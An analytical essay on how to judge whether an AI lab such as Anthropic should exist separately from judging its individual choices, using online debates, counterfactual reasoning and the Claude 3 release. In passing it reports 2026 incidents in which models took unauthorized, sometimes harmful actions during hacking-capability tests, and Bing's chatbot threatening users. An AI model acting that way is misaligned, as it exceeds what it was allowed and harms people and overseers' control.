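# Judging Whether an AI Lab Should Exist and Judging Its Individual Decisions

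## Two questions about one company

People can ask whether an AI company should exist at all, and whether it made a good decision on a particular occasion, such as when it released a model or opposed a law. Someone can answer no to one question and yes to the other without contradiction, because each involves comparing the company with something different, though people often answer both at once. The best-documented dispute over these questions concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its founders justified starting it by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, some of the people building it should care about safety. Critics and supporters have watched its conduct closely ever since.

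Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, members of LessWrong, a discussion site where many users worry that AI could end in disaster, started a thread called *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, where anyone could post claims about the company and others could mark whether they agreed. One commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site (the next reply calls him Oliver), wrote that Anthropic had "caused a lot of harm". He said the company was one of the main drivers of an arms race in AI capabilities and had badly distorted the incentives of people who work on AI safety and governance. But he doubted that Claude 3 had added much to either harm. He did not think the release had been very dangerous, though he would have if the model had been as far ahead of its rivals as the published test results suggested.

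In that comment, Habryka was assessing both how much damage Anthropic had done overall and how much of it one product had added. Someone who read only the first half would expect him to condemn the release, while someone who read only the second might take him for a supporter of the company.

### Anthropic and the race

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the usual examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees. At OpenAI, he had co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

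Anthropic is now one of the most valuable companies in the world. On November 19, 2026, it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). So people who ask in late 2026 whether Anthropic should exist are asking about a very large public company that hardly anyone is in a position to close.

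The question matters because of what people in this dispute call catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, for instance because humans permanently lose control of AI systems. The term does not cover biased software or lost jobs, though these are real harms too. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Fortune (2026) cited in September, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. It is odd that the second figure is higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and its figures are better read as a sign that many specialists took the danger seriously than as estimates to use in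 calculations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the danger of AI seriously. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He was just as unhappy that politicians had since shifted their attention mostly to AI's opportunities. Much of the argument about Anthropic is therefore among people who agree that the technology could go terribly wrong but disagree about whether someone who believes that should be building it.

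The most common charge against the company is that it feeds race dynamics, the pressure on competing labs to build or release sooner, or with less care, because rivals might do so first. When one lab releases a stronger model, a competitor's customers and investors notice. The competitor brings its next release forward, perhaps by cutting short its safety tests, and the first lab then has to respond. Labs can speed up in this way even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

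People inside the labs describe similar pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to another Fortune report (2026). Fortune also noted that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Coxon is one person, and he was explaining why he quit. The letter is harder to attribute to a personal grievance, but neither his account nor the letter shows how much of the pressure comes from any one company.

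Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubts that mutual pressure fully explains the race. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that the race is not simply a coordination problem, because too many of those involved want to race. If he is right, removing one lab would relieve less pressure than the chain of reactions suggests, since the others would race anyway. This view is convenient for an employee of a frontier lab, which is a reason to check it but not to reject it.

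### What each verdict compares

An existence verdict is a judgment on whether a lab's existence makes the world better or worse, or does a wrong. It covers the whole lab, including its research, products, lobbying, effect on rivals and whatever it will probably do later. The baseline for comparison is a world without the lab. For Anthropic, that comparison has to account for where its researchers, customers and investors' money would have gone instead. The verdict can guide anyone deciding whether to found such a company, work for it, invest in it or use the law to stop it.

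Some judgments about whether a lab should exist do not rest on comparing outcomes. Another commenter in the *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* thread, who was "not thrilled that Anthropic exists", argued partly that the company had hastened the race and so lowered humanity's chances. The commenter also objected that a company which might cause human extinction is making a decision on behalf of everyone alive, most of whom would be furious if they understood it, and that this is wrong even if somebody else would do it anyway. Showing that a rival would have filled Anthropic's place answers the argument about consequences but not the objection about consent.

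A decision verdict is a judgment on one choice by a lab, compared with the other choices open to it at the time. A lab that releases a model, for example, could instead have released it a month later, released it to fewer people, or kept it. The comparison takes the lab's existence as given. It also judges managers by what they knew or could have found out when they made the choice, because they could not have acted on anything else. A reckless release is therefore still reckless if it happens to do no harm. This verdict is useful to managers, employees arguing with them, outsiders who want a choice reversed, and other labs considering the same choice.

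At the time of the thread, Anthropic did not offer Claude in the European Union, and one user argued that it should. The user reasoned that because the model was already out, making it legally available in more places was very unlikely to increase the risk from AI, while Europeans who might contribute to safety research would contribute less without it. This argument takes the company and the release of the model as given, so a reader who regretted both could still accept every step.

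A little arithmetic shows why the answers can come apart. Write V for how well things go, and suppose a lab has to choose between option *a* and option *b*:

- existence verdict, if the lab chooses *a*: V(lab, *a*) − V(no lab)
- decision verdict on *a*: V(lab, *a*) − V(lab, *b*)

In an invented example, the world scores 100 without the lab, 90 with the lab if it tests a model for another month before release, and 85 if it releases the model at once. Testing for the extra month is a good decision because it reduces the lab's harm from 15 points to 10, but the world would still be better off without the lab.

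The term for the world without the lab appears only in the first line. No discovery about what would have happened without Anthropic can therefore settle, by itself, whether Anthropic should have released a particular model. In the other direction there is a connection, but a limited one. Each good decision improves the existence verdict by exactly as much as the decision was worth, and it turns a bad verdict into a good one only if it outweighs everything else on the account. (None of this arithmetic applies to someone who thinks that founding the lab was a wrong in itself. That person may see no sum of later good deeds that would cancel it.)

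Users of the poll put both kinds of claim in a single list. "Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive" is an existence verdict. Counterfactual impact means the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk" is about a decision. Other entries were forecasts, such as that there was more than a 10% chance that Anthropic would at some point stop development for at least a year because of its safety evaluations. A forecast like that is not a verdict of either kind, but it matters a great deal to an existence verdict because the case for a careful lab depends on what the lab will do when being careful requires sacrifice.

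### Four combinations

With two verdicts that can each come out good or bad, there are four positions to hold, and each of them makes sense.

*A good lab and a good decision.* One user in the poll was happy to see a model trained in Anthropic's way near the frontier. The user expected it to have a good influence on which AI systems people build next, even if it made those systems arrive sooner.

Another entry in the poll was that Anthropic had worsened the race by marketing Claude 3 as a significant advance over OpenAI's GPT-4, whether or not it was one. A reader can agree with this and still think the company's overall impact is positive. The complaint is about the advertising, not the release, which Anthropic could have announced more quietly.

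*A bad lab, a bad decision.* In this case, a critic believes that Anthropic has brought dangerous AI closer without enough benefit to justify it, and that releasing Claude 3 made things worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the company could have done harm over the years without this release adding to it.

Fortune reported that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions during tests of hacking ability. Some of those actions caused real-world harm or could have. A person who wishes neither company existed can still strongly prefer that they pause and investigate. Habryka's comment makes a similar point, although "not very dangerous" is weaker praise than "good".

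For some decisions, the two questions are harder to separate. Anthropic's sale of $81.3 billion of shares mainly gave the company the means to continue and grow, so anyone who thinks it should not exist has an obvious reason to call the sale a bad decision.

### Whether the people in charge mean well

People often confuse these two questions with a third, which is whether the people who run the lab care about safety. A critic on LessWrong once urged Anthropic's employees to stop doing capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. The critic doubted that the company cared about safety as an institution, and also held that its part in the AI race made everyone more likely to die, and to die sooner. Someone replied that whether Anthropic's capabilities work helps or harms humanity's chances of survival is a separate question from whether its people are trying to help. The replier strongly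 believed that they were trying, but was unsure whether they were helping and suspected that Anthropic's people were unsure too.

The separation is right, but the replier's reason for trusting Anthropic's motives is weaker than it looks. The replier asked why its leaders would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with those of humans) then killed them along with everyone else. The same could be said of the leaders of every other lab, including those the replier presumably trusts less. The argument also depends on people seeing clearly how much danger they are creating. The commenter who was not thrilled that Anthropic exists expected people with money, status and influence to gain to talk themselves into all sorts of things, which would make them wrong even though they mean well.

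A lab's motive does not settle the verdict on its decision either. If a lab pauses training because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, the pause protects the public just as much as one made for reasons of conscience.

Motive does matter for predicting what a company will do, and prediction is especially important for Anthropic because its founders asked people to accept the company based on how it would behave. But good intentions may help least when they are most needed. The same commenter thought Anthropic might well stop and warn others if it saw an obvious sign of danger, but worried more about an ambiguous one. Stopping for months would hurt the company's investors and make it harder to raise more money, and the more likely a false alarm seemed, the stronger the pressure would be not to investigate properly. Those investors were private backers when the commenter wrote this, but since November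 2026 they have included anyone who buys the company's shares.

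## What it means to ask whether a lab should exist

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

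One signatory is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Another is Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who helped start a movement to speed AI up. They can agree that Anthropic is not a safe company, but they are unlikely to agree on what should happen to it.

### Four questions

"Should Anthropic exist?" can mean at least four things: whether its founders should have started it in 2021, whether the world would be better if it had never existed, whether it should close now, and whether the law should allow any company to do what Anthropic does.

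Starting Anthropic was a choice, so it is fair to judge the founders by what they could have known at the time. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei's personal conflicts with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. A reasonable bet can turn out badly, so someone can defend the founders' choice and still wish, given everything that followed, that the company had never existed.

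Closing Anthropic now would not undo what it has already done. If its early success persuaded investors that the world had room for another AI lab, they would stay persuaded. Anyone who asks whether it should close therefore has to set aside its past effects and ask where its people, money and models would go. Many of its more than 5,000 employees would presumably take jobs at OpenAI or Google. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before the share sale, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its suppliers would need other customers for that computing, most likely Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic could delete its models, but shareholders and creditors would much rather sell them.

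A person could consistently believe that Anthropic should never have started and that shutting it down in 2026 would make matters worse. Someone else could think that the lab did useful work while its models were weak but should stop now that they are dangerous. In practice, very few people can act on the answer. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a formal role in governing the company.

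The question about the law concerns every AI company. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI on their own. Such a ban would also bind OpenAI and Google. Someone can want the ban and also want Anthropic to continue until it passes, much as a government can keep its nuclear weapons while negotiating to abolish everyone's.

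Anthropic's position is roughly that it wants industry-wide limits but will not slow down alone. In June 2026 it was urging its rivals to pursue an unprecedented system of arms control for AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as offering to let outside evaluators work inside the company, while insisting that anything further must cover the whole industry. The position is coherent, but Anthropic gives up little until the others agree.

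### What "no Anthropic" could mean

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem. Many studies have estimated how much obesity shortens life by comparing death rates among people of different weights. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that these studies do not specify which ways of changing people's weight they are comparing. A heavy person could reach a body mass index of 20 through exercise or liposuction, and the two might affect that person's lifespan differently. On this view, "the effect of obesity" has no definite value until someone specifies the intervention used to change weight.

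"A world without Anthropic" is about as vague as "a body mass index of 20". In the notation of the previous section, where V stands for how well things go, the company's effect depends on the intervention *i* that removes it:

- effect of Anthropic's existence, relative to *i* = V(actual world) − V(world after *i*)

One intervention would prevent all frontier labs, perhaps through a treaty signed before 2021. Another would take Anthropic's founders out of the industry and leave the frontier to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A third would keep the founders at OpenAI, where they would make the company's models stronger but also argue for caution from the inside. Suppose, for illustration, that the world scores 65 as it is, 100 with no frontier labs, 70 with the founders out of the industry and 60 with the founders still at OpenAI. Measured against these alternatives, Anthropic's effect is −35,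 −5 or +5. Three people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the company has done good, because each has a different alternative in mind.

Comparing today's world with one that has no frontier labs is the right way to decide what the law should allow, but a poor way to judge Anthropic, because it counts the harm done by all the labs against one company. In August 2026 a LessWrong user made this complaint about Anthropic's critics, arguing that the realistic alternative to Anthropic was a frontier with just OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rather than "nothing". The user asked whether that world would have had as many safety tests, as much cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, or the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic's success may bring to AI safety, and gave their own verdict as "Uncertain".

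The complaint is fair, but constructing a two-lab baseline takes more than removing Anthropic, because OpenAI might have behaved differently without it. OpenAI might have released models more slowly because it had less competition, or tested them less because no rival was publicizing its testing. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's actual conduct, which already includes its reaction to Anthropic.

The most carefully specified baseline is in a joke entry in an earlier LessWrong poll. The entry proposed that at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind is better for the world than an alternative in which, just before the founding, a time-travelling activist discreetly pays the founders $10 billion not to start the company and to leave the industry for 30 years, and the plan works. This specifies who leaves the industry, when, and for how long, and it rules out the founders staying at OpenAI or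 starting another lab a year later.

Even so, the bribe has side effects, just as liposuction does. Founders who worry about AI and have $10 billion might spend it on campaigning or on safety research outside the industry, so part of the difference between the two worlds would come from the money. The date also matters, because paying off Anthropic's founders in 2021 leaves OpenAI and DeepMind in place, while paying off DeepMind's founders in 2010 might remove all three labs. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman.

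Defenders of the epidemiologists' rule hold that an intervention must be well defined but need not be humanly possible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, accepted that the rule does not logically require feasible interventions, but complained that its defenders had left the notion of an intervention entirely unclear. The time traveller example supports both points. Time travel is impossible, yet the example makes the question of whether a lab should exist clearer than most serious discussions do. A determined reader can still keep finding details it leaves open.

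Others reject the rule. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would stop researchers from treating conditions such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation and a signatory of the statement against Anthropic, argued in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that obesity has effects of its own. He holds that practical interventions have side effects, which researchers have to allow for, but that the effect of obesity exists regardless.

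Pearl's view helps with narrow claims about a lab. If a rival copied one of Anthropic's safety policies, we can say that Anthropic influenced that rival without specifying a scenario in which Anthropic doesn't exist. The view helps much less with judging the company as a whole, because that judgment depends partly on what 5,000 employees and a great deal of money would otherwise have been doing, and no one can determine that without choosing an alternative scenario.

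An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, shows how easily people debating a lab's existence can have different alternatives in mind. After Amazon invested in Anthropic, one user argued that without Anthropic the money would have gone to an AI company indifferent to safety. Anthropic was therefore in effect taxing the world's interest in AI, at a rate the user guessed to be 50%, and spending the proceeds on safety. Another replied that without Anthropic no other company would have been able to compete with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had nothing to invest in. A third pointed to two other AI startups, xAI and Inflection, though they might have got going only because Anthropic had intensified the race. It then emerged that one participant had been imagining a world in which Anthropic existed but turned Amazon down.

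The disagreement is large even if the guess that 50% goes to safety is right. If $8 billion invested in Anthropic would otherwise have gone to a careless lab, Anthropic moved $4 billion from capabilities to safety. If the money would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, Anthropic added $4 billion to safety and $4 billion to capabilities.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They may be right, but the world might still be no safer without Anthropic. The leading lab is the most likely to build the first uncontrollable system, and if it vanished, another lab would take the lead.

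### The founding argument

Anthropic's founders gave reasons for starting the company, and these are best taken one at a time. The company set most of them out in a long public statement of its views in March 2023. Claude's constitution, the document published in January 2026 in which Anthropic describes the character it wants its model to have, puts them more briefly. It calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

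1. Extremely powerful AI may arrive soon, and it may go badly.
2. It will arrive whether or not this group of people builds it.
3. Making it safe requires research on the most capable models.
4. A lab whose founders put safety first will stay more careful than its rivals, and will make them more careful too.
5. The safety that such a lab adds outweighs the speed it adds to the race.

**Powerful AI may come soon.** In 2023 Anthropic compared the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and thought it could begin within a decade, because models improve predictably as they grow and the computing power used for the largest was growing tenfold each year. The company admitted that nearly everyone who has said such things about their own work has been wrong. Progress has since continued on problems such as logical reasoning, where skeptics expected it to stall. That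 powerful AI may come soon is now the premise that the company's critics in the safety movement are least likely to dispute, and many of them think Anthropic understates the danger.

Critics strongly challenge the argument that powerful AI is coming anyway, because Anthropic's founders did so much to bring it closer. A 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post arguing against the company points out that Amodei and his colleagues scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and published the research showing others that scaling worked. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its leaders would not pool the company's computing power to train one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. The post relies on the journalist Karen Hao, who concluded from her reporting on OpenAI that no other company in China or Silicon Valley invested in scaling without reservation before ChatGPT. Even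 Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI was in doubt until a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 won over Bill Gates.

This is strong evidence that large language models would have arrived later without these people. It is weaker evidence against founding Anthropic, because most of it concerns what they did at OpenAI. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and DeepMind was putting more resources into language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without Anthropic's founders. The founders had helped create the situation that made a careful rival look necessary, which is a reason to be wary of their judgment. But quitting the field in 2021 would not have reversed that situation.

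The critic suggests that Anthropic's founders could have done something other than quit, such as looking for allies and fighting to prevent dangerous scaling by every available means. That option belongs on the list of baselines, though Anthropic's defenders tend to omit it and it is unclear whether it would have worked. The critic holds up Timnit Gebru as an example, a researcher whom Google forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Her case shows that people could object at the time, but also that a company might largely ignore them.

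The claim that AI is coming anyway also leaves open when it will arrive. Even if AI is inevitable, one company can make it come sooner. If Anthropic has brought dangerous systems forward by a year, governments and safety researchers have lost a year of preparation. Every lab can also use the same reasoning. If each one builds because it expects the others to, the claim is true partly because they all believe it.

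Anthropic called the need to do safety research on frontier models a major reason for its existence. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow, so researchers who study only weak systems may miss the problems that matter.

A commenter in the 2024 LessWrong thread about Anthropic proposed a good test of this premise. The test is whether Anthropic would still build bigger models as fast as it does if it were the only leading lab and nobody could catch up for a long time. The commenter guessed not, because researchers understand existing models so poorly that they still have plenty to learn from them. If that is right, competition explains Anthropic's pace, rather than the need for research. Anthropic can answer that it has rivals, and that safety methods developed on old models may fail on the ones those rivals are about to release.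 This answer is reasonable, but it makes the premise depend on the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. It also leaves open whether outside researchers could do the work if labs gave them access to their models.

**A careful lab will stay careful, and others will follow.** An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. There is some evidence that others followed. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards it says it will apply to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies soon afterwards. The 2025 critic sees this as a loss because the companies were adopting a weak standard of their own instead of the stricter methods engineers use in aviation and medicine. The British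 government had also asked leading companies for such policies ahead of a summit, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for their spread.

On whether Anthropic has stayed careful, Hao judged that it came to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance. The LessWrong user of August 2026 disagreed, and thought Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on most measures of safety even though it had not kept to its original scaling policy. The 2025 critic accepts that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but replies that "less reckless" is still reckless. This does not really contradict the defenders, who compare Anthropic with OpenAI, while the critic compares it with what a safe company would do. The founding argument depends only on the comparison with OpenAI.

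It does, however, need the difference to last, and the prospectus is discouraging on that point. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the company as planning its business around recursive self-improvement and claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company naturally tries to sound as ordinary as possible in a document written for investors and lawyers, but the investors who read this one now own part of the company.

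**The safety gained outweighs the speed added.** Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023. It said that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If the problem is easy, things will probably go well whatever Anthropic does. If it is moderately hard, the company's research could make the difference. If it is close to impossible, the company's job is to prove that and raise the alarm, so that the world stops developing dangerous AI.

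Suppose, again with invented numbers, that having Anthropic at the frontier is worth 10 points in the middling case, 0 in the easy case, and −10 in the near-impossible case, where every lost month matters. Its expected value is then 10 × (*p* − *q*), where *p* is the probability of the middling case and *q* is the probability of the near-impossible one. Someone who thinks alignment is probably tractable will therefore approve of the founding, while someone who agrees with them about everything Anthropic has done but thinks alignment is nearly hopeless will not. Anthropic says it would sound the alarm in the near-impossible case, but how much that improves the −10 depends on how one expects the company to behave.

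This explains a good deal of the bitterness between Anthropic and its former allies. Much of the apparent dispute about the company is about the technology. The 2024 commenter thought Anthropic's strategy could work only in a narrow range of circumstances, where safety is fairly easy and keeps up with capabilities.

### Risk without consent

All five premises concern consequences, so they don't address the same commenter's other objection, that nobody asked the people whose lives are at risk. The commenter said Anthropic estimates the chance of a "pessimistic world" at about 33%, but the 2023 statement gives no probability for any of its three possibilities. Amodei has guessed at a 10% or 20% chance that things go wrong, which is still unlikely to reassure people who never agreed to the risk.

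Anthropic's share sale makes the complaint more vivid. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone put off by this warning could decline to buy the shares, but they would still be exposed to the risk, as would everyone else.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic is reducing a risk that already existed. If the chance of extinction would be 10% without the company and is 8% with it, everyone alive is safer, and it seems odd to say Anthropic has wronged them. But part of that 8% comes from Anthropic's own models. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will does wrong even if the operation improves her chances, because the decision was hers. People who see AI the same way think that lowering the total risk does not justify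 imposing some of it on others without their consent.

The surgeon's patient could have refused and lived with the result, but no single person can refuse AI on behalf of humanity, and people today disagree about it. Some are ill and would accept considerable risk for faster medical research. This makes consent hard to obtain, but it hardly entitles a private company to decide for everyone. That objection applies equally to OpenAI and Google, so it supports a law covering all of them better than it supports singling out Anthropic.

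### George and the weapons job

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams presents a hypothetical case that tests the reasoning behind the company. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. That is partly why the colleague wants George to have the job.

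Someone who judges acts only by their results will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this was far from obvious. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which differs from their responsibility for what they fail to prevent. In his view, telling George that he must drop one of his deepest convictions because somebody else would behave worse attacks his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his beliefs.

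The founding argument has a similar form, but starting a lab differs from taking the job George was offered. George would fill a single post and keep the zealous chemist out of it. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI replaced them and carried on, so the world had another frontier lab. Staying at OpenAI would have been closer to taking George's job. Starting Anthropic was more like George opening a second weapons laboratory because he distrusts the people running the first. That might still be for the best, but "someone else would do it anyway" no longer shows that it is, because the first laboratory keeps operating alongside the second.

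George would also help by working slowly. He is a better choice than the other chemist because he lacks enthusiasm for the work. Anthropic cannot help this way, since a lab that falls far behind loses the influence that was supposed to justify it. It has to do the dangerous part of the work about as energetically as its rivals and do the rest of the work better than they do.

The founders are better placed than George in one respect, because starting an AI company did not betray their convictions. George thinks nobody should make the weapons, while the founders believe that powerful AI could do enormous good if people build it well. Williams's worry about integrity applies more directly to someone who thinks no company should be building such systems and is considering a job at one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed a similar choice before joining Anthropic.

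Williams accepted that results can sometimes decide the matter. In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty innocent villagers shot, and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams supposed Jim should probably do it. If founding Anthropic cut the chance of human extinction by even one percentage point, far more lives were at stake than in Jim's village, and Williams's view allows that the founders may have been right. But unlike Jim, who knew what would happen if he refused, the founders had to guess.

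## What it takes to judge one decision: the release of Claude 3

Anthropic's founders had to guess how a whole industry would develop. Managers deciding whether to release one model have less to guess about, and outsiders can check more of their reasoning. Judging such a decision requires listing the options the lab really had, working out what its managers knew, choosing a standard to judge them by, and separating the quality of the choice from its outcome.

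Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, as three models called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The dispute was mostly about Opus, the most capable. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then almost a year old and still the leading model. Opus would alarm nobody today, but people who worry about AI argued about its release for months, and their arguments cover almost everything that can go into a verdict on a decision.

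### The options

Much of the argument treated the choice as one between selling Opus and not selling it. Anthropic had at least five options:

- release all three models with a triumphant announcement, as it did
- release all three with a modest announcement that compared Opus with the best version of GPT-4
- sell Haiku and Sonnet, which did not threaten GPT-4, and keep Opus for research
- give Opus only to safety researchers and a few customers
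- wait until OpenAI or Google released something stronger, much as Anthropic had held back the first Claude in 2022

How good the release looks depends on the alternative it is compared with. Waiting would have put the least pressure on OpenAI, but Anthropic would also have lost the most revenue. Anthropic charged sixty times as much for Opus as for Haiku, so Opus was the product for customers with money to spend. With a more modest announcement, Anthropic would have received less press coverage and perhaps made fewer sales.

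Critics also proposed steps that were compatible with the release. In a discussion of *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic said that Anthropic should be calling for a worldwide pause, trying to agree with other labs to slow down, and warning politicians that AI might soon automate all office jobs. The critic added that Anthropic could do all this while continuing to compete. If so, Anthropic could have done all this and still released Opus, so its failure to do it is a separate complaint from any objection to the release.

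Anthropic's case for working on frontier models doesn't settle whether it should have released Claude 3 either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dario Amodei said that a lab could give up the frontier if staying there cost too much, but he doubted that research on weaker models would teach it enough, or quickly enough. That is a reason to train Opus, though Anthropic could have trained and studied it without selling it. The main reason to sell it was to fund the next generation of models, since each generation costs far more than the last.

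### What Anthropic knew

Anthropic announced that Opus beat its peers on most of the common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The margins were often small. For example, Opus scored 86.8% and GPT-4 86.4% on a widely used test of general knowledge, according to *Claude 3*, an Understanding AI newsletter article from the week of the release.

GPT-4 had also improved since its launch. The LessWrong post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons used the original version from March 2023. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on every test where both had scores. Opus was probably better on a set of very hard science questions, but nobody had yet tried those on GPT-4 Turbo. One reader gave both models 267 word puzzles from the *New York Times* game Connections, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's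 27.3.

A user who had argued that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier decided that it did, at least a little, after working with it for a full day and finding it noticeably better at programming and mathematics than its test scores suggested. So Anthropic's managers had a model roughly level with the best one on sale and better for some purposes. They had also tested it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and reported that it fell short of the thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

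The people deciding whether to release Claude 3 did not know what OpenAI had yet to release or how it would respond. They could guess that a company that had finished GPT-4 well over a year earlier had something better on the way. This made Opus less likely to change OpenAI's plans, though a manager who wanted to release Opus would also have wanted to believe that guess.

### Whether the release made AI more dangerous

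The usual objection was that the release was "bad for race dynamics". Logan Riggs, an AI safety researcher, thought people were using this phrase for several different claims, and wrote an analysis separating them.

One claim is that OpenAI would hurry its next model. Riggs reasoned that to release a model three months early, OpenAI would have to cut three months from the initial training, the later training with human feedback, the safety tests or the work on the product. It needed a model better than Claude 3, so it was unlikely to cut training, which left the safety tests and the product. Riggs was not very worried about poor testing of GPT-5 itself, because few people expected that model to end the world, but OpenAI might get used to testing less and do the same with a model that could. He also thought poor testing could help, because an embarrassment with GPT-5, like Microsoft's Bing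 chatbot threatening some of its users in 2023, might frighten OpenAI into testing the following model properly.

Another claim is that OpenAI would spend less on safety research. Riggs doubted that it could reassign its safety researchers, who had different skills and did not want the other work, and he expected outsiders to hear about it if OpenAI tried. He was less confident about future hires and chip purchases, since OpenAI might have given more of those to safety if it had felt further ahead.

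Riggs put leaks of technical knowledge in a separate category, because they can bring powerful AI closer without making anyone cut corners on safety. Rivals might learn something by probing Opus from outside, or by seeing it do something they had thought impossible. They might also learn from Anthropic's employees, who can change jobs or talk at parties. But employees could spread that knowledge even if Anthropic never released the model. Riggs concluded that this last worry is about whether Anthropic should do capabilities work at all, not whether releasing Claude 3 was bad.

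If a complaint about a release would apply equally had the lab kept the model to itself, it is about something other than the release. Much of the criticism of Claude 3 was of this kind, including the charge that Anthropic was drawing talented people into capabilities work.

Some of Riggs's arguments for the release fail the same test. He thought the release was probably not harmful on balance, partly because Anthropic's place at the frontier had led OpenAI to put more effort into safety and to publish its own scaling policy. But that policy came out before Claude 3, so the only influence that can be attributed to the release is whatever Anthropic would have lost by holding Opus back, which is harder to estimate and presumably smaller. The revenue from Opus is an effect of the release, but as Riggs acknowledged, whether it counts as a benefit depends on whether one trusts Anthropic to spend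 it well.

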